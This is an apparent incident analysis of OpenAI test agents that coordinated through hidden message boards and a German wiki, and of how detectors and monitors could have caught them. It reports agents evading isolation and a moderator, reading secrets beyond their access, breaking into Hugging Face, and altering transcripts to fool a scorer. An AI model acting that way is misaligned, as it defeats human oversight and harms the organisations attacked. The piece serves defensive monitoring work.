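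The July 19 alert for calls to the system that manages accounts and permissions went off at 12:03 UTC. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the monitoring tool's own sensors, which shows that a slow response can put the detector at risk.

At first, OpenAI did not connect this alert with Hugging Face, which had announced the break-in three days earlier. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. The two companies identified the attackers by comparing records.

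All three of OpenAI's automated alerts came on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI does not mention staffing as a factor, and three alerts are too few to show that it mattered. But Hugging Face, where the attackers did most of their damage on a weekend, has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes "any day of the week".

### How reliable is the record?

METR's investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from July 7 or later. The notes in May, the July 19 alert and the quality of OpenAI's response were outside its scope. Most of the dates in the table therefore come only from OpenAI's own account.

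METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which it estimates contain a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The agents had altered some of these records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators, but METR could not rule out subtler changes.

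The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyse them. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but doubted that it would have caught a lie.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But METR acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR's account of the agents' motives depends more on these judgements than the approximate numbers of agents and messages do.

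### Why the alarms were not enough

The first automated alert came 46 days after the first note, and OpenAI took another 22 days to stop the tests for good. A better statistical detector could have shortened only the first period, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during the second.

The alerts also measured side effects of the coordination (a network scan, an overloaded server and unusual account activity), not contact between agents. In July, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board, according to METR. An alarm set to go off when ten supposedly isolated agents exchanged notes would have given OpenAI about two days' warning before Hugging Face's servers first revealed any secrets.

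The share of the store's activity that involved real software packages would have been another useful aggregate. By July 20, the part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries. Excluding the messages, METR estimated that fewer than 5% of these looked like ordinary use, based on a sample that GPT-5.6 Sol selected. Nobody has published the normal share, but it is very likely higher.

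OpenAI had direct evidence of coordination from June 27, when responders found the message board. Yet OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. They knew that someone had taken over a server, so they repaired it. The repair removed the agents' notes but did not change their tendency to write new ones.

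An organisation has to add up weak evidence from separate incidents, much as a CUSUM adds up scores. A team's sighting of the board in May, the port sweep in June and the takeover of the store in July could each have had a narrow explanation. Together, they showed agents repeatedly using the same store to communicate and get around restrictions.

Lowering the alarm thresholds would probably have made little difference. If the port-sweep alert had come a week earlier, the on-call staff might well have made the same decision. Detection theory measures the delay until an alarm, on the assumption that someone then acts on it.

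### Could a detector have caught the first notes?

OpenAI has not published daily counts for May, so we have to infer the answer from how the store worked. Some counts would have changed even in the first weeks, but a few notes would not have been noticeable in the store's total traffic.

The number of files that agents saved for themselves is more promising, because the store was meant to supply packages. The monitor would have to ignore the package copies that the store saves automatically. If an average of one agent a week saved a stray file for a harmless reason, and these events were independent, three or more would fall on the same day only about once in six years. An alarm set at three files a day would probably have missed the single note on May 12, but could have gone off once other agents started replying.

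Even so, stray files are imperfect evidence. OpenAI found that agents in training often wrote the first notes as reminders to themselves or to test a system, and that other agents came across them later. So the operator might get false alarms from agents that had no contact with other agents.

A better measure is how many agents read a file that another agent wrote. Two agents that install the same package may just have similar tasks, but an isolated agent has no legitimate reason to read another agent's file. The normal number is zero, so the operator would hardly need statistics. A single confirmed case would show that the isolation had failed, and this probably happened on May 13.

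The shared login would have made this harder to measure. If every agent uses the same account, the store's log may not show which agent wrote a file and which read it. The operator would need separate accounts, or a way to match each request to the agent's own container (the isolated software environment it runs in).

The operator could also look for coordination in the reasoning that agents write out as they work. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the attack. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. Giving serious cases more weight could have revealed this change, which a detector that counted every case equally would probably have missed. A baseline measured during that run would also have included some coordination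 as normal.

Changes in the tests could cause false alarms. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board when it let them reason for longer. An operator who raised the reasoning limit would see more coordination even if the model had not changed, so the operator would need separate baselines for different settings.

### The dormant wiki

In September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had also communicated through public websites. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, found about 18,000 posts, most of them on DSEWiki, an old German-language wiki for programmers. The agents were working on timed research questions and used the site to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The researchers believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI later confirmed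 that agents had used the wiki, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

For the site, this was about as clear as a change point can be. People had edited the wiki only about 20 times in the previous ten years. If edits at that rate were independent, two would fall on the same day about once in 180 years. But people often save several edits in one sitting, so an alarm set at ten edits a day would be more sensible than one set at two. The agents made their first successful edit on May 24, and in the week from June 16 they made about 13,000, or nearly 1,900 a day.

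A human moderator noticed the activity and cleaned up what looked like spam on June 2, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). By June 19, agents had noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ". The moderator could see that something was wrong but had little reason to suspect AI agents.

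Counting posts by author would have hidden much of the activity. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents used about 3,700 names, or only about five posts per name. Grouping posts by network would have worked far better, because 98.5% of the suspected edits on DSEWiki came from addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

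The same edits could easily go unnoticed in a company's total traffic. Suppose OpenAI's agents requested an average of ten million web pages a day, with a standard deviation of 5%. The busiest week on the wiki would then have raised the daily total by about 0.004 standard deviations. A count of attempts to write to websites might also have missed the edits, because the wiki's old software accepted changes through the kind of request that normally only reads a page.

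OpenAI could have set an alarm that counted how many agents with different tasks visited each website and compared that number with the site's past visits. But ordinary research could also set it off, because agents with similar questions have good reasons to visit the same sites, and each new batch of questions would send them to new ones. The alarm would be more useful if it covered only requests whose web address contained an editing command.

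It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Von Arx and colleagues infer that it discovered the wiki in June and probably stopped the agents. Addresses they associate with OpenAI first visited the site on June 21, and the agents' edits stopped abruptly the next day. Thirty-three such addresses visited on June 26. The timing supports this inference, but the agents might have stopped for another reason, and there was another short burst of edits on July 1 and 2. Willison quotes a Reuters report from September 4, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which doesn't establish the month.

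If the researchers are right, some people at OpenAI already knew about one unauthorised message board when responders found another on June 27 and let the test continue. OpenAI told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on that incident. Even if the two groups of agents had no contact, the wiki would have been evidence that OpenAI's agents tended to create such boards.

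Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, emphasises that outside researchers found the messages by searching the web. They had asked an AI model which kinds of website would accept edits through ordinary page requests, and its suggestions included old wikis. They were searching for a known type of channel, which required no baseline or alarm.

Most other sites would have been harder to identify from their traffic. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most had only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence is unconfirmed. A few strange posts on one site could easily be spam, but similar posts on many sites are stronger evidence of a common source.

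Even heavy activity can be hard to attribute on a very large site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says OpenAI agents sent it millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to its public database of facts. This traffic may have contributed to an outage in May in which half of outside queries timed out, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikimedia published its findings only in October, according to Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). It also found that agents had left notes in a shared writing tool, but these apparently did not lead to coordination.

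### OpenAI's planned changes

OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the July activity, but it had turned them off to measure the models' full hacking ability. One of these safeguards detects dangerous hacking requests, and OpenAI found that it would have flagged the high-risk work in ExploitGym. It would have been of limited use for finding the coordination, though, because it would also have flagged agents honestly taking a hacking test.

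Auto-review, another safeguard, has a second model check actions that need special permission. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. This result is more relevant because the reviewer checks individual actions, not just the subject of the task. OpenAI has not said how often auto-review would have flagged agents that followed the rules.

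OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and aims to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It says the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One that found the board wrote, "We've found other agents!" But OpenAI made this assessment after using its knowledge of the incident to improve its methods, so it doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a different kind of coordination.

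OpenAI also plans to add more sensors on individual computers, checks for unusual volumes of network traffic, and decoys that no legitimate program should touch. The number of times programs touch a decoy should therefore have a baseline near zero. OpenAI lists unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs among the events that should trigger a response, but does not explain how it will measure this.

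The most important change may be to how staff respond after an alarm. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts will reach someone at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds. Under the pause rule, the June 27 alert should have led to a pause if OpenAI had classed it as serious enough, because the responders had confirmed that agents were using an unauthorised channel.

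A rule that pauses work by default makes false alarms more expensive, and OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate for the new system.
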